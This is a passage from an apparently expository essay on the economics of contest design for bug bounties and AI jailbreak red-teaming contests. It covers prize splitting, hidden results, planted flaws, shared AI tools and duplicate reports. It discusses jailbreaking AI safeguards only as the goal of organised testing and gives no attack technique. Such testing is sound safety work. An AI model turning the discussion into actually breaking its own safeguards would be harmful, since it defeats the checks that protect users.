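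Rivals can also discourage search without affecting anyone's beliefs. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models participants who pay for each random draw from a known distribution, see only their own draws, and compete for a prize for the best result. With 10,000 dollars at stake, a cost of 100 dollars per draw and no limit on draws, each of ten participants keeps drawing until they get a result in the top 10 per cent. With twenty participants, each stops at a result in the top 20 per cent and makes half as many draws on average, because the added competition reduces the profit from searching. How the organiser divides the money among the ranks makes no difference in this model, as long as last place receives nothing.

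### Four designs in two rounds

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2017) studies an organiser who wants a single success and doesn't know whether it is possible. The organiser can give the whole prize to the first person who succeeds or split it equally among everyone who succeeds, which Halac and colleagues call equal sharing. The organiser can also announce each success immediately (a public contest) or reveal nothing until the end (a hidden contest).

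They explain the effect of these choices with an example of two participants and two rounds. Suppose the prize is 40 dollars, an attempt costs 6 dollars, and the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.7 as before. Ada and Bruno can each make one attempt per round, and they share the prize if they succeed in the same round. If both try in the first round, a success is worth 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 = 26 dollars on average. An attempt is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 26 = 14.56 dollars, which is more than it costs, so both try.

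Under public winner-take-all, the contest ends if either succeeds. If both fail, the probability that the flaw exists falls to

0.8 × 0.3² / (0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2) = 0.265.

If both try again, the second attempt is worth 0.265 × 0.7 × 26 = 4.8 dollars to each, less than its cost, so they won't both continue. One of them might, because a person searching alone doesn't risk sharing the prize, which raises the attempt's value to 7.4 dollars.

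Now suppose the organiser uses a hidden split pot. Ada has failed and doesn't know how Bruno did. With probability 0.382 he succeeded, in which case the flaw certainly exists and a success would earn her half the prize. With probability 0.618 he failed too, and she is in the same position as in the public contest. Her second attempt is worth

0.382 × 0.7 × 20 + 0.618 × 4.8 = 5.3 + 3.0 = 8.3 dollars,

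so she tries again. Bruno does the same if he has failed.

The chance of at least one success is 72.8 per cent after the first round. It rises to 77.8 per cent if one person continues after both fail, and to 79.4 per cent if both continue. It can't exceed 80 per cent, the probability that the flaw exists.

| Design | Value of a second attempt to someone who has failed | Chance of at least one success |
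|---|---|---|
| Public winner-take-all | 4.8 if the rival failed, 0 if the rival succeeded | At most 77.8% |
| Public split pot | 4.8 if the rival failed, 14 if the rival succeeded | At most 77.8% |
| Hidden winner-take-all | 3.0 | 72.8% |
| Hidden split pot | 8.3 | 79.4% |

The values assume that a rival who has failed also tries again. Under hidden winner-take-all, a second attempt is worth only 4.6 dollars even if the rival has given up, so both competitors stop.

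### Why hiding and sharing work only together

Sharing the prize in a public contest adds an incentive to try only after somebody has succeeded. Once Bruno has found the flaw, Ada knows that it exists and that half the prize is still available, so she pays 6 dollars for an attempt worth 14 dollars to her. The organiser gains nothing if she succeeds, because Bruno has already found the flaw. If both fail, the organiser does want another attempt, but the public split pot gives Ada exactly the same incentive as winner-take-all. Sharing may even reduce effort in the first round, since a participant can wait to see whether the other succeeds.

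Hiding results without sharing the prize is worse than doing neither. Ada can still hope that Bruno has succeeded, which would mean the flaw exists, but he would then have already won the money. She can win the prize only if he has failed, and his failure makes the flaw less likely to exist. Because his result is hidden, she may also keep working after the prize is gone.

With both changes, Bruno's possible success becomes a reason for Ada to continue, accounting for 5.3 of the 8.3 dollars that her second attempt is worth. She doesn't know whether he has succeeded when she makes the attempt, so the organiser also gets it when he has failed. The drawback is that some work is wasted, since about 38 per cent of second attempts in the example come from someone whose rival has already succeeded.

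None of this would help if everyone knew that the flaw existed, or if participants used such unrelated approaches that one person's failure revealed nothing about another's chances. In either case, a public winner-take-all contest would be best.

### Which design is best

In their main model, Halac and colleagues let any number of participants search continuously and stop when they like. A participant who has found nothing in a public winner-take-all contest continues as long as the probability that the flaw exists is at least

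c / (λw),

where c is the cost of a day's work, w the prize and λ the daily discovery rate.

In the earlier jailbreak example, suppose the prize is 50,000 dollars and a day's work costs 200 dollars. Everybody stops when the probability that a flaw exists has fallen from 50 to 20 per cent. That takes 69 days of work in total, and the chance of a discovery by then is 37.5 per cent. Ten participants reach that point in a week and four in 17 days, so adding participants makes a public contest faster but no more likely to succeed. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), which models a race whose first stage may be impossible, suggests that a government with a crucial but uncertain project consider assigning it privately to one firm.

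With a hidden split pot, each of four participants searches for up to 26 days, and the chance of success rises to 43.8 per cent. A participant who has failed for that long still thinks there is a 37 per cent chance that the jailbreak exists, and would expect to keep 54 per cent of the prize after sharing it with any others who succeed. With ten participants, the chance of success is 44.5 per cent.

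Two conditions settle which design is best among all those in which an earlier success never earns less than a later one:

- Public winner-take-all is best if λw/2 < c, meaning that someone who knew the flaw existed wouldn't search for half the prize.
- A hidden split pot is best if λw/N > c, where N is the number of participants. Someone who knew the flaw existed would then search even if everybody else had already succeeded.

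Between these cases, the organiser should split the pot and announce successes only once n people have succeeded, where n is the largest number for which λw/n is at least c. Everyone else then stops searching. With ten participants in the jailbreak example, n is five, because a sixth success would earn too little to be worth the search. Halac and colleagues prove this for rules that give all participants the same information and involve no random announcements.

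In this model, public winner-take-all can be the clear choice only if participants think a flaw is more likely than not to exist. Nobody starts searching unless p × λw exceeds c. If p is at most one half, λw/2 must then exceed c too, so the condition for public winner-take-all fails.

If the organiser can choose the size of the prize, the best design also depends on how valuable the discovery is. A very valuable discovery justifies a prize large enough that it is best to keep successes hidden and split the prize. A less valuable one calls for a smaller, winner-take-all prize, with successes announced publicly. A universal jailbreak in a model that could help build weapons seems valuable enough to justify the large, shared prize.

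### Tests in the laboratory

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested the two-round version with 56 people, most of them students at the University of Alaska Anchorage. The prize was 40 dollars, and anyone who passed up an attempt kept 6 dollars. An attempt meant drawing a poker chip from a bag of 20, and a green chip won. A ten-sided die determined whether success was possible. If it landed on 1 or 2, all the chips were black, and otherwise some were green. When the bag had green chips, the probability of drawing one was 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

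For all four designs and all five probabilities, each person stated whether they would draw again after failing. They could then withdraw from any contest altogether. At the end, the experimenters picked one task at random and paid people for it.

In theory, the hidden split pot does better at a success rate of 0.75, public winner-take-all does better at 0.25, and there is no difference at the other three rates. At 0.75, a person who searched alone after two failures would only break even, so both should stop in the public contest. The results matched this prediction well. Second attempts were 60 percentage points more common under the hidden split pot than under public winner-take-all. People also copied successes when the contest was public and the prize shared. At the same success rate, they were 59 percentage points more likely to try again if their rival had succeeded than if both had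 failed.

At 0.25, the public contest showed no advantage, but this is weak evidence against the theory because the predicted difference depends on a few cents. A second attempt costs 6 dollars. If the rival also tries again, that attempt is worth 6.06 dollars under public winner-take-all and 5.86 under the hidden split pot. At 0.75, the corresponding values are 3.75 and 7.97. The experiment therefore had a good chance of showing an advantage for the hidden split pot but little chance of showing one for public winner-take-all.

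Behaviour departed from the theory more clearly under hidden winner-take-all. In theory, nobody should have tried again after a failure, but many people did. Hiding results should also never help when one person takes the whole prize, yet at a success rate of 0.75, second attempts were 43 percentage points more common than in the public winner-take-all contest. Sharing the prize made second attempts more common by another 16 points. At a success rate of 0.05, two thirds of people entered contests that, according to the theory, they should have avoided.

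Deck and Kimbrough conclude that hidden split pots may be best in more situations than the theory implies. This conclusion calls for caution because they introduced the designs in a fixed order, starting with the hidden split pot, although participants could go back and change their answers. They also told participants the exact probability that success was possible, which no red-teamer knows.

A larger experiment casts doubt on the benefit of secrecy by itself. In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare had 360 students compete in pairs to solve two puzzles in a row, with the whole prize going to whoever finished both first. In some contests there was a 40 per cent chance that the first puzzle had no solution. When it did have one, the chance that at least one player solved it was 12 percentage points higher if the pair could see each other's progress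 live than if they couldn't. The difference was only marginally significant, but the theory had predicted the opposite effect.

That theory comes from *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir. A rival's partial success encourages others by showing that the task is possible, but it also puts them behind. In the experiment, players who learned that they were behind tended to quit. The best rule was a compromise in which the organiser promised at the outset to reveal both players' progress at a set time. Compared with complete secrecy, this made a solution to the first puzzle 15 percentage points more likely, and players quit less often. It worked best when the announcement came at about the time by which 50 or 60 per cent of the first solvers in earlier secret contests had finished.

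Bimpikis and colleagues point out that an organiser can also make such announcements by awarding intermediate prizes, as Netflix did in its contest for a better film-recommendation algorithm. In a jailbreak contest, an award for the first partial jailbreak could serve the same purpose. Everyone would learn that the safeguards can be broken, but also that someone has a lead.

### Planting a flaw

Organisers can reduce the doubt about being paid by making sure there is a flaw to find. In *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske propose that a firm plant a flaw in its own software and offer a reward for finding it. The planted flaw has no value to the firm, but it attracts people who may find real flaws during the same search.

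The proposal extends the earlier model in which people with different costs decide whether to search. Each real flaw now exists only with some probability, so part of the prize budget may go unspent because there was nothing to find. The organiser can use that money to reward people for finding a planted flaw. One planted flaw is enough, because a reward attracts the most people when it is for the flaw that is easiest to find.

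In the paper's example, written here in dollars, two people have search costs spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. A flaw exists with probability one half, each searcher finds an existing flaw with probability one half, and finding it is worth $20,000 to the firm. The budget is $5,000.

| Rewards | Share of people who search | Chance of finding the real flaw, if it exists | Firm's average gain |
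|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 for the real flaw | 12% | 12% | 882 |
| About 3,400 for the real flaw and 1,600 for a planted one | 22% | 21% | 1,111 |

The calculation assumes that every searcher finds the planted flaw. Planting stops being useful once the budget exceeds about 9,400 dollars, because the firm can then offer a reward for the real flaw that is large enough to attract as many searchers as it wants.

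Planting a flaw is most worthwhile when real flaws are valuable and likely to exist, and the budget is small. Although planting is meant to counter doubt about whether a flaw exists, the likelihood of real flaws matters because the organiser pays for the planted flaw in any case, and attracting searchers brings no benefit if there is nothing real for them to find.

Participants need proof that the planted flaw was there from the start, especially if nobody finds it. The firm can publish a cryptographic commitment to the altered code before the contest. The commitment hides the code until the firm reveals it at the end, and prevents the firm from changing it in the meantime. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could convince participants in advance that the flaw exists, but these proofs are still hard to produce for practical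 software. A notary could also vouch that the flaw exists.

The organiser can also use the number of people who report a planted flaw to estimate roughly how many are searching and how far they have got. This makes a lack of real findings easier to interpret. The organiser can also deal first with reports from people who found the planted flaw, since they have shown that they can do the work. This is useful because fewer than a quarter of reports on large bounty platforms are valid.

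The main weakness is that a search in this model is a single decision that gives a participant a chance of finding each flaw. Real participants can aim for the planted flaw and leave once they find it, particularly if it is easy. They also learn nothing from finding it about whether a real flaw exists, so it gives them little reason to keep searching. A planted flaw near the code the organiser is most worried about would probably help more than one that anybody can find in an hour. For jailbreaks, a laboratory would have to train a weakness into a test copy of the AI model, and the paper doesn't examine whether searching for it would lead participants to real weaknesses.

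### When an organiser can stay silent

The case for a hidden split pot assumes that a second success is worthless, but a vendor that wants coverage also values later findings. Halac and colleagues note that a public split pot is sometimes best when the organiser wants each participant to succeed. News of one success then encourages work that the organiser wants.

Participants may also tell each other how they are doing. If λw/N is at least c, someone who has succeeded has reason to keep quiet, because the news would make rivals search harder and leave everyone a smaller share. In a larger field, a winner might gain by announcing the success, if rivals concluded that too little of the prize was left to be worth the work. But rivals would want proof, and they could copy a working jailbreak if they saw it. Reports of failure are harder to control. Participants who complain in a chat room that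 nothing works spread the discouragement that the organiser is trying to prevent, whether or not they are telling the truth.

A live leaderboard makes successes public. If the organiser can't turn it off and wants only one success, winner-take-all is the best rule in this model. A leaderboard that shows which methods succeed also influences which approaches competitors try. Lemus and Temnyalov (2021), in *Diversification and Information in Contests*, find that information about which technology is better directs effort towards it but reduces the variety of approaches. They conclude that organisers should reveal less when the prize is larger or there are more competitors.

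Secrecy is hardest to maintain when a flaw is dangerous. A vendor that learns of a serious flaw in software already in use has to fix it at once, and the fix may reveal that somebody has succeeded. The hidden contest also has to run until its deadline, while a winner-take-all contest can end with the first valid report. Halac and colleagues show that a hidden contest with a shared prize can still make success more likely when delay is harmful, but the organiser must weigh that advantage against the wait. A laboratory testing an unreleased model can keep a success secret more easily, because it can leave the contest copy unchanged while its engineers work on the flaw in another copy.

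## Participants who share tools and methods

Participants' luck can be linked even if nobody announces any results, which violates the theorem's assumption that their luck is independent. Ada, Bruno and Chen may all run the same AI model on the same code, or start from a jailbreak that somebody published last week. All three then do well or badly together, depending on whether the shared method suits the target.

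Whether sharing matters depends on what participants share. The calculations below apply Drugov and Ryvkin's model to hypothetical contests with ten equally able participants.

### Luck that shifts everyone's score

Suppose each participant's score is e + X + Z, where e is effort, X is individual luck, and Z is the same for everyone, perhaps because the target is easy for the tool they all use. Z doesn't affect the ranking, so Ada beats Bruno if her effort and luck add up to more than his. The best prizes therefore depend only on the failure rate of X.

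Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, count among the advantages of tournaments that errors shared by all workers don't affect who wins. For example, a supervisor might undervalue everybody's work, or a counting machine might run too fast. Such errors make the income of piece-rate workers less predictable. In 1983, Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey showed that a tournament works better than separate contracts for each worker if the shock that affects all workers varies enough.

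Luck that participants share cancels out when they are ranked against each other, but not when they must meet a fixed standard. Suppose individual luck is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a fixed payment goes to everyone who meets a standard that half of them usually meet. The incentive per unit of payment is 0.40. If participants learn that the target is two standard deviations harder than usual for their tool, the incentive falls to 0.05 at the same level of effort. Prizes based only on rank would motivate them as much as before. Shared doubt about whether a flaw exists is also a common shock, because nobody can qualify if there is no flaw.

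### Luck that counts for more or less

A target can also change how much luck matters. In some programs the flaws are spread evenly, while in others they sit in a few clusters, so more depends on who happens to look there. Suppose a participant's score is e + S × X, where e is effort, X is luck, and S is the same for everyone. If S is 2, the incentive halves under every prize schedule, as noted earlier. If participants choose their effort before they know S, the incentive is multiplied by the average of 1/S. Either way, the factor is the same for one prize as for nine, so the best number of prizes doesn't change.

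A shared S can still mislead an organiser who looks at results from many contests together. Suppose each person's luck is a normal draw divided by the size of another normal draw. Their luck then follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no average. If each of the ten participants has a separate divisor, three equal prizes are best, with an incentive of 0.062, compared with 0.045 for a single prize. If everyone in a contest shares one divisor, a single prize gives a stronger incentive than three, 0.123 compared with 0.085.

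Any one participant's luck has the same distribution in both cases. The best schedule differs because, once the divisor is fixed, the luck that separates people within a contest is normally distributed. An organiser can avoid the mistake by comparing the gaps between neighbours within each contest, since a shared S multiplies all those gaps equally.

### Correlated scores

With normal luck, a single number can describe how much participants share. Let ρ be the correlation between the luck of any two of them, and write each person's luck as

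√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × U,

where Z is common, U is individual, and both are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The common part cancels, which leaves individual luck with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ). Narrower luck brings neighbours closer together, so incentives grow by a factor of

1/√(1 − ρ).

At a correlation of 0.75, the factor is 2. A single prize remains best because individual luck is still normally distributed and so has an increasing failure rate (IFR).

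If effort e costs e²/2 and the prize budget is set to 1, effort equals the incentive. With 10,000 dollars in prize money, each participant spends 118 dollars when luck is independent and 474 dollars when its correlation across participants is 0.75. If costs rise more steeply, effort grows less as the incentive rises. With a cost of e³/3, doubling the incentive raises effort by 41 per cent.

If the individual part of luck follows a Pareto distribution, equal prizes for all but the last-place participant remain best, however large the common part is. For every distribution, effort rises under all prize schedules when individual luck becomes less dispersed, meaning that the distance between any two of its percentiles shrinks. Drugov and Ryvkin note that this condition is also necessary for the ranking of effort to hold for any number of participants and any prizes.

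### When effort decides the ranking

Incentives can't keep growing as the correlation approaches 1, because a shared tool removes the luck that the equilibrium requires. In the example with an effort cost of e²/2, a single prize no longer supports an equilibrium in which all participants choose the same effort once the correlation exceeds about 0.83.

At a correlation of 1, whoever works hardest wins. Economists call such a contest an all-pay auction because all participants bid by putting in effort, which they can't get back, and only those who work hardest earn anything. The table shows average effort per participant.

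| Correlation | One prize | Three equal prizes | Nine equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.154 | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.024 |
| 0.75 | 0.308 | 0.213 | 0.034 |
| 0.9 | no common level | 0.337 | 0.054 |
| 1 (all-pay auction) | 0.257 | 0.330 | 0.442 |

The order in the last row is the reverse of the first. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) prove in *Turning Up the Heat* that this happens in general when participants are equal and effort costs are convex. Making prizes more unequal or adding participants then always discourages effort, and the best schedule pays everyone the same except the person in last place. Ryvkin and Wu find that this remains true if participants are moderately averse to losses.

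Kim and colleagues reproduce the argument. If everybody worked equally hard, anyone could win by doing slightly more, so in equilibrium participants keep their effort unpredictable by choosing it at random. Competition reduces their average profit to zero. If ten participants compete for 10,000 dollars in total prizes, each therefore spends 1,000 dollars on average, however the prizes are divided, as long as last place gets nothing.

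The schedules differ in how much that spending varies. Under a single prize, moderate effort is nearly always wasted, so people either gamble on a very large effort or hardly try. A participant spends less than 20 dollars half the time, and occasionally close to 10,000. Under nine equal prizes, a participant spends at least 1,109 dollars half the time and never more than 1,111. When each further hour costs more than the one before, steady spending buys more hours than the same amount spent in bursts, so the single prize yields less effort for the same average cost. If every hour cost the same, the schedules would yield equal effort, and if each further hour cost less, the single prize would yield the most.

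Under the theorem, the same nine prizes are also best when the noise has a decreasing failure rate (DFR), but for a different reason. The theorem's result depends on the noise and not on the cost curve, whereas the all-pay auction has no noise and its result depends only on the cost curve. So if equal prizes succeed among participants with identical tools, that doesn't show that luck has a heavy tail.

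Few contests are likely to come close enough to this limit for nine prizes to be best. In the example, nine prizes don't match the 0.257 of the single-prize all-pay auction until the correlation exceeds about 0.995. Sharing among fewer people can help at lower correlations, since three equal prizes still support a common level of effort at a correlation of 0.9.

Average effort may also be the wrong goal for an organiser who needs one very deep search. In the all-pay auction, the highest effort among the ten participants averages 0.98 under a single prize and can't exceed 0.47 under nine equal prizes. Such an organiser could reasonably prefer the single prize, even though it discourages the other nine participants.

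The result changes again if participants can choose how risky their approach is, for example by leaving the shared tool for an untested idea. Kim and colleagues show that with convex costs, everyone then makes the same effort whatever the prizes are (0.316 in this example). More unequal prizes only spread the scores further apart. Winner-take-all may therefore give people with the same tool a reason to try something different, though a wider spread doesn't guarantee that they search in different places.

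### More effort, fewer discoveries

Correlated luck can raise effort and still leave the organiser worse off. Suppose a universal jailbreak requires a score of at least 2, and the participant with the highest score receives the whole prize even if no one reaches 2. If luck is independent, effort is 0.154 and each of the ten participants has a 3.2 per cent chance of finding the jailbreak, so the chance that at least one finds it is 28 per cent.

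At a correlation of 0.75, effort doubles and each participant's chance of success rises to 4.5 per cent. But the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 16 per cent, because participants now tend to succeed or fail together. It would have been 12 per cent without the extra effort, which therefore recovers only about a quarter of the loss. An organiser who measured only total effort would see a large improvement, even though the contest had become much less likely to answer the organiser's question.

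Shared tools can also reduce coverage if the participants who use them report the same flaws. However, ρ is only loosely related to coverage, because it measures whether participants' scores rise and fall together, not whether their findings match. Two people who each report five flaws may have all five in common or none. An organiser needs to record both the scores and the overlap in findings to know whether shared tools are a problem.

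### Do AI tools find the same flaws?

In 2026, maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began to complain about duplicate bug reports. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reports that project leader Linus Torvalds said researchers with similar AI tools repeatedly find the same flaws. The kernel documentation's *security bugs* page now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

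Kernel developer Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in early 2026. He says most of the recent reports were correct, and that duplicates, which had never occurred before, now arrived daily.

The volume of reports could explain part of this, since the number of duplicates grows faster than the number of reports even if everyone searches independently. Matches on the same day are harder to explain by volume alone and suggest a common cause, such as the release of a new model. The maintainers haven't given a duplicate rate, so the contribution of each is unknown.

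In *HoF-Bench*, a controlled test, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten inexpensive AI models search eight software projects for 95 known flaws, with four passes per model. Twenty-one of the flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. If the models' successes had been independent, each of these groups would have contained fewer than one flaw on average, given each model's success rate.

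Most of this agreement probably arises because some flaws are easier to find than others. Of the 21 flaws that every model found, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP code, while nine of the 11 that no model found were in C. People with different tools would also tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. A better test of whether sharing a model adds to the overlap is to compare repeated passes of one model with single passes of several. Using several models helped a little. Four passes of the best model found 65 flaws, while one pass from each of the four leading models found 68 on average, even though the other three were weaker.

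Repeated runs of one model also differ. On average, a single run found 68 per cent of what the same model found in four. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran four models twice each on an application. Between 35 and 83 per cent of the confirmed flaws that a model found turned up in both of its runs. Two participants who run the same model therefore get somewhat different results, even before they add their own ideas.

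Repeated runs seem to agree more on familiar flaws. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) repeated each scan five times and compared the findings with those of a conventional scanner. All five runs reported 134 of the 158 findings that matched the scanner's, but only 22 of the 161 that didn't, and 80 of those 161 appeared only once. Some of the unmatched findings may be false alarms, so this doesn't prove that models vary more on real but unusual flaws. It does suggest that findings will overlap most on flaws an organiser could have found with an ordinary scanner.

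Repairs show a similar pattern. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 flaws and found only two flaws that exactly one model could fix. But models that fail to repair the same flaws may still overlook different ones.

Much of this evidence comes from people with a commercial interest in the subject. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, whose AI system originally found all 95 flaws in their test, so the set leaves out flaws that such systems miss. They also told the models which files to examine, so the test could not show whether the models would have looked in different places. Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, which sells the scanner they used as a reference. *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (Sprague, 2026) argues that hunters who all use the same frontier models share the same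 blind spots. Sprague runs HackerOne, which depends on human hunters.

These tests all concern software, so they don't measure whether automated red-teamers find the same jailbreaks. That overlap could be larger or smaller than the overlap in software.

The software results suggest that an organiser could avoid paying for what shared tools find by running the common tools before the contest and excluding whatever they turn up. Prize money would then go mostly to findings those tools missed. In the test by Simecek and colleagues, twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 of the 95 flaws for 66 dollars, although a real organiser wouldn't know which files to point them at. Torvalds asks people to submit a patch along with the report, since somebody else has probably found the same bug.

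## Who takes part, and what extra reports cost

The theorem assumes a fixed number of participants who are equally able and indifferent to risk, and an organiser who can check their work for free. A public bug bounty meets none of these conditions. Anyone can enter, from full-time professionals to people who submit a chatbot's answer. An engineer has to read each report.

### Unequal skill

In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, Moldovanu and Sela (2001) study the contests mentioned earlier in which results depend on differences in ability rather than luck. Whoever makes the greatest effort wins. Effort x costs a participant c × γ(x), where a lower c means greater ability. Each participant knows their own c and how ability is distributed, but not anyone else's c.

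Suppose there are three participants, each with a c equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Bruno, at 0.9, has a 4 per cent chance of being the ablest and a 32 per cent chance of being second. In equilibrium abler people always work harder, so with a single prize Bruno has a 4 per cent chance of winning and hardly tries. A second prize gives him a better chance of winning something, so he has more reason to work. Ada, at 0.5, is sure to come first. With a second prize she would lose less by coming second, so she works less.

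The table shows effort, calculated from the paper's formulas, when the cost is c × x² and the budget is 1. In this example, Moldovanu and Sela find that the best split between two prizes is about 63 and 37 per cent of the budget.

| Participant | One prize | 63% and 37% | Two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablest (c = 0.5) | 1.24 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Middling (c = 0.75) | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Weak (c = 0.9) | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
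| Average over all abilities | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The second prize nearly doubles the weak participant's effort, but average effort rises by only about 4 per cent because the most able participant works a quarter less. An organiser who needs one very deep search would still prefer the single prize.

If costs are linear (c × x), offering two equal prizes instead of one makes the most able 37 per cent of participants work less and the other 63 per cent work more, and average effort falls by 15 per cent. One prize is always best in these contests if costs are linear or concave. Convex costs can reverse this because the most able people cut their most costly hours, while weaker people add less costly ones. *Effort-Maximizing Contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) reaches a similar result for contests with many participants. Many prizes of different sizes are best if costs are convex or people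 dislike risk, and a few large prizes are best if costs are concave or people enjoy risk.

The best prize structure may therefore depend on whether participants search by hand or run AI agents. People who search in the evenings find each further hour harder to spare, so their costs are convex. The hundredth run of an AI agent costs about the same as the first, so costs are closer to linear, which favours a single prize.

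An organiser could also try to keep weaker participants out, for instance by charging an entry fee, but there is still a case for a second prize. In the example with convex costs, any fee lowers total effort under a single prize, and two prizes without a fee produce more.

### Disappointment

People who dislike losing may respond badly to a contest that nearly everyone loses. In the model of Ryvkin and Wu, participants compare what they receive with what they might have received, and a shortfall hurts more than an equal gain pleases. If a prize is worth v and someone wins it with probability p, their expected disappointment is

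θ × p × (1 − p) × v,

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much such feelings count relative to money.

Disappointment is greatest when p is one half. With ten participants and a single prize of 10,000 dollars, someone who raises their chance from 10 to 11 per cent gains 100 dollars on average, but also raises their hopes, which adds 79 × θ dollars of expected disappointment. With nine equal prizes of 1,111 dollars, raising the chance from 90 to 91 per cent is worth 11 dollars and also reduces disappointment, by 9 × θ dollars. In general, loss aversion multiplies the incentive from r equal prizes among n participants by

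1 − θ × (1 − 2r/n).

It weakens the incentive when fewer than half of the participants receive a prize and strengthens it when more than half do. Ryvkin and Wu prove that the best number of prizes never falls as θ rises, whatever the shape of the noise.

How much loss aversion raises the best number of prizes depends on the noise. With 15 participants, the best number rises from 7 to 11 in an example with Burr noise and from 1 to 8 with Gumbel noise, which describes a race to be first. It stays at 1 with uniform noise, and with Pareto noise it is 14 even without loss aversion. In a race among ten people with θ = 0.5, loss aversion reduces the incentive from a single prize from 0.090 to 0.054, and four equal prizes give the strongest incentive, 0.065.

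The case for winner-take-all in races is therefore weaker than it would be if participants cared only about average payments. A meta-analysis that Ryvkin and Wu cite found that people typically feel losses about twice as strongly as gains. But bounty hunters may mind losing less than most people do, since they choose work in which most of their reports earn nothing.

### Participants who choose risky approaches

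Participants also choose how much risk to take. A red-teamer can work through a list of known jailbreaks, which gives a modest but fairly reliable result, or spend the week on an untested idea that will probably fail. Kim and colleagues compare this choice with the Rainhill Trials of 1829, in which a railway company sought the best locomotive. One entry, Cycloped, was fairly predictable because a horse powered it. Another, Novelty, was a new kind of engine that could have performed exceptionally well or failed badly.

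In their model, a participant chooses how much effort to make, then can swap the resulting score for any gamble with the same average and no negative scores. Someone whose effort would earn 0.3 points can keep the 0.3 or take a one-in-ten chance of 3 points. If effort costs are convex, participants choose the same effort under every prize schedule (see the discussion of shared tools).

With ten participants, a budget of 1 and a cost of e²/2, nobody aims for a score above 3.16 times the first prize's share of the budget, because a higher score would not earn enough to justify the risk.

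| Prizes | Highest possible score | Average score of the best of ten | Chance that somebody reaches 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.16 | 1.66 | 40% |
| Nine equal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0% |

If a universal jailbreak requires 2 points, a prize schedule can produce one only if first prize is at least 63 per cent of the budget. With a single prize, however, half of the participants score less than 0.01. This matters little to a laboratory that wants to know whether anyone can break its safeguards, but it is a drawback for a vendor that wants many ordinary flaws found or an organiser who dislikes unpredictable results. Kim and colleagues think some sharing may be worthwhile in such cases.

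The model assumes that risky approaches cost no more than safe ones. Kim and colleagues explain that if risky approaches do cost more and effort costs are convex, a single prize produces less effort than any other prize schedule, because it encourages the most risk. If making results reliable costs extra instead, a single prize produces the most effort. Flaw-finding seems closer to the first case, since standard tools are cheap and a new technique takes time to develop. A small extra cost for risk would slightly reduce effort under a single prize but would be unlikely to remove its large advantage in the best score.

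### Open and invited contests

Opening a contest to everyone changes the number of rivals as well as their skill. With a single prize and heavy-tailed luck, more rivals can reduce total effort. Ryvkin and Drugov show more generally that, with a single prize and quadratic costs, total effort rises with the number of participants if the luck distribution has an increasing failure rate and falls if it has a decreasing one. The table gives total effort for a cost of e²/2.

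| Participants | Normal | Gumbel | Exponential | Burr (x³ version) | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

These figures assume an equilibrium in which everyone chooses the same effort. Under the Burr noise used earlier, total effort peaks at five or six participants. When luck is heavy-tailed, an organiser offering one prize might therefore do better to invite a few teams than open the contest to everyone.

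Sharing the prize money is an alternative to limiting entry. If a third of the participants receive equal prizes under the same Burr noise, total effort is 1.52 with ten participants and 1.58 with a hundred. The fall in total effort under Pareto noise also depends on the cost of effort. With a steeper cost of e³/3, total effort under a single prize rises slightly, from 1.35 with ten participants to 1.41 with a hundred, because each person's effort responds less to the weaker incentive.

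There is little evidence on whether crowds discourage effort in this way. Ryvkin and Drugov know of one experiment that varied the shape of the noise. Total effort rose with the number of participants, but all three noise distributions had increasing failure rates, so the experiment couldn't have shown the fall that the theory predicts for heavy-tailed noise.

Total effort is also a poor measure for an organiser who wants the best single result, because a larger crowd is more likely to include someone very lucky. In an example with Gumbel noise, the average best performance falls by about 1.5 per cent between three and six participants and then rises. A laboratory looking for one universal jailbreak has little reason to limit entry on these grounds.

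In an open contest, participants rarely know how many serious rivals they have. About 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix contest, and many never became active. Ryvkin and Drugov find that announcing the number of active participants does not change average effort when costs are quadratic.

### Why small prizes attract junk

A better reason to limit entry is the work of checking reports. When the 86 private programmes described earlier opened to the public, they received about 23 more reports a week, six of which described new flaws. If checking a report costs 100 dollars in engineers' time, checking the extra reports costs about 380 dollars per new flaw, before any reward.

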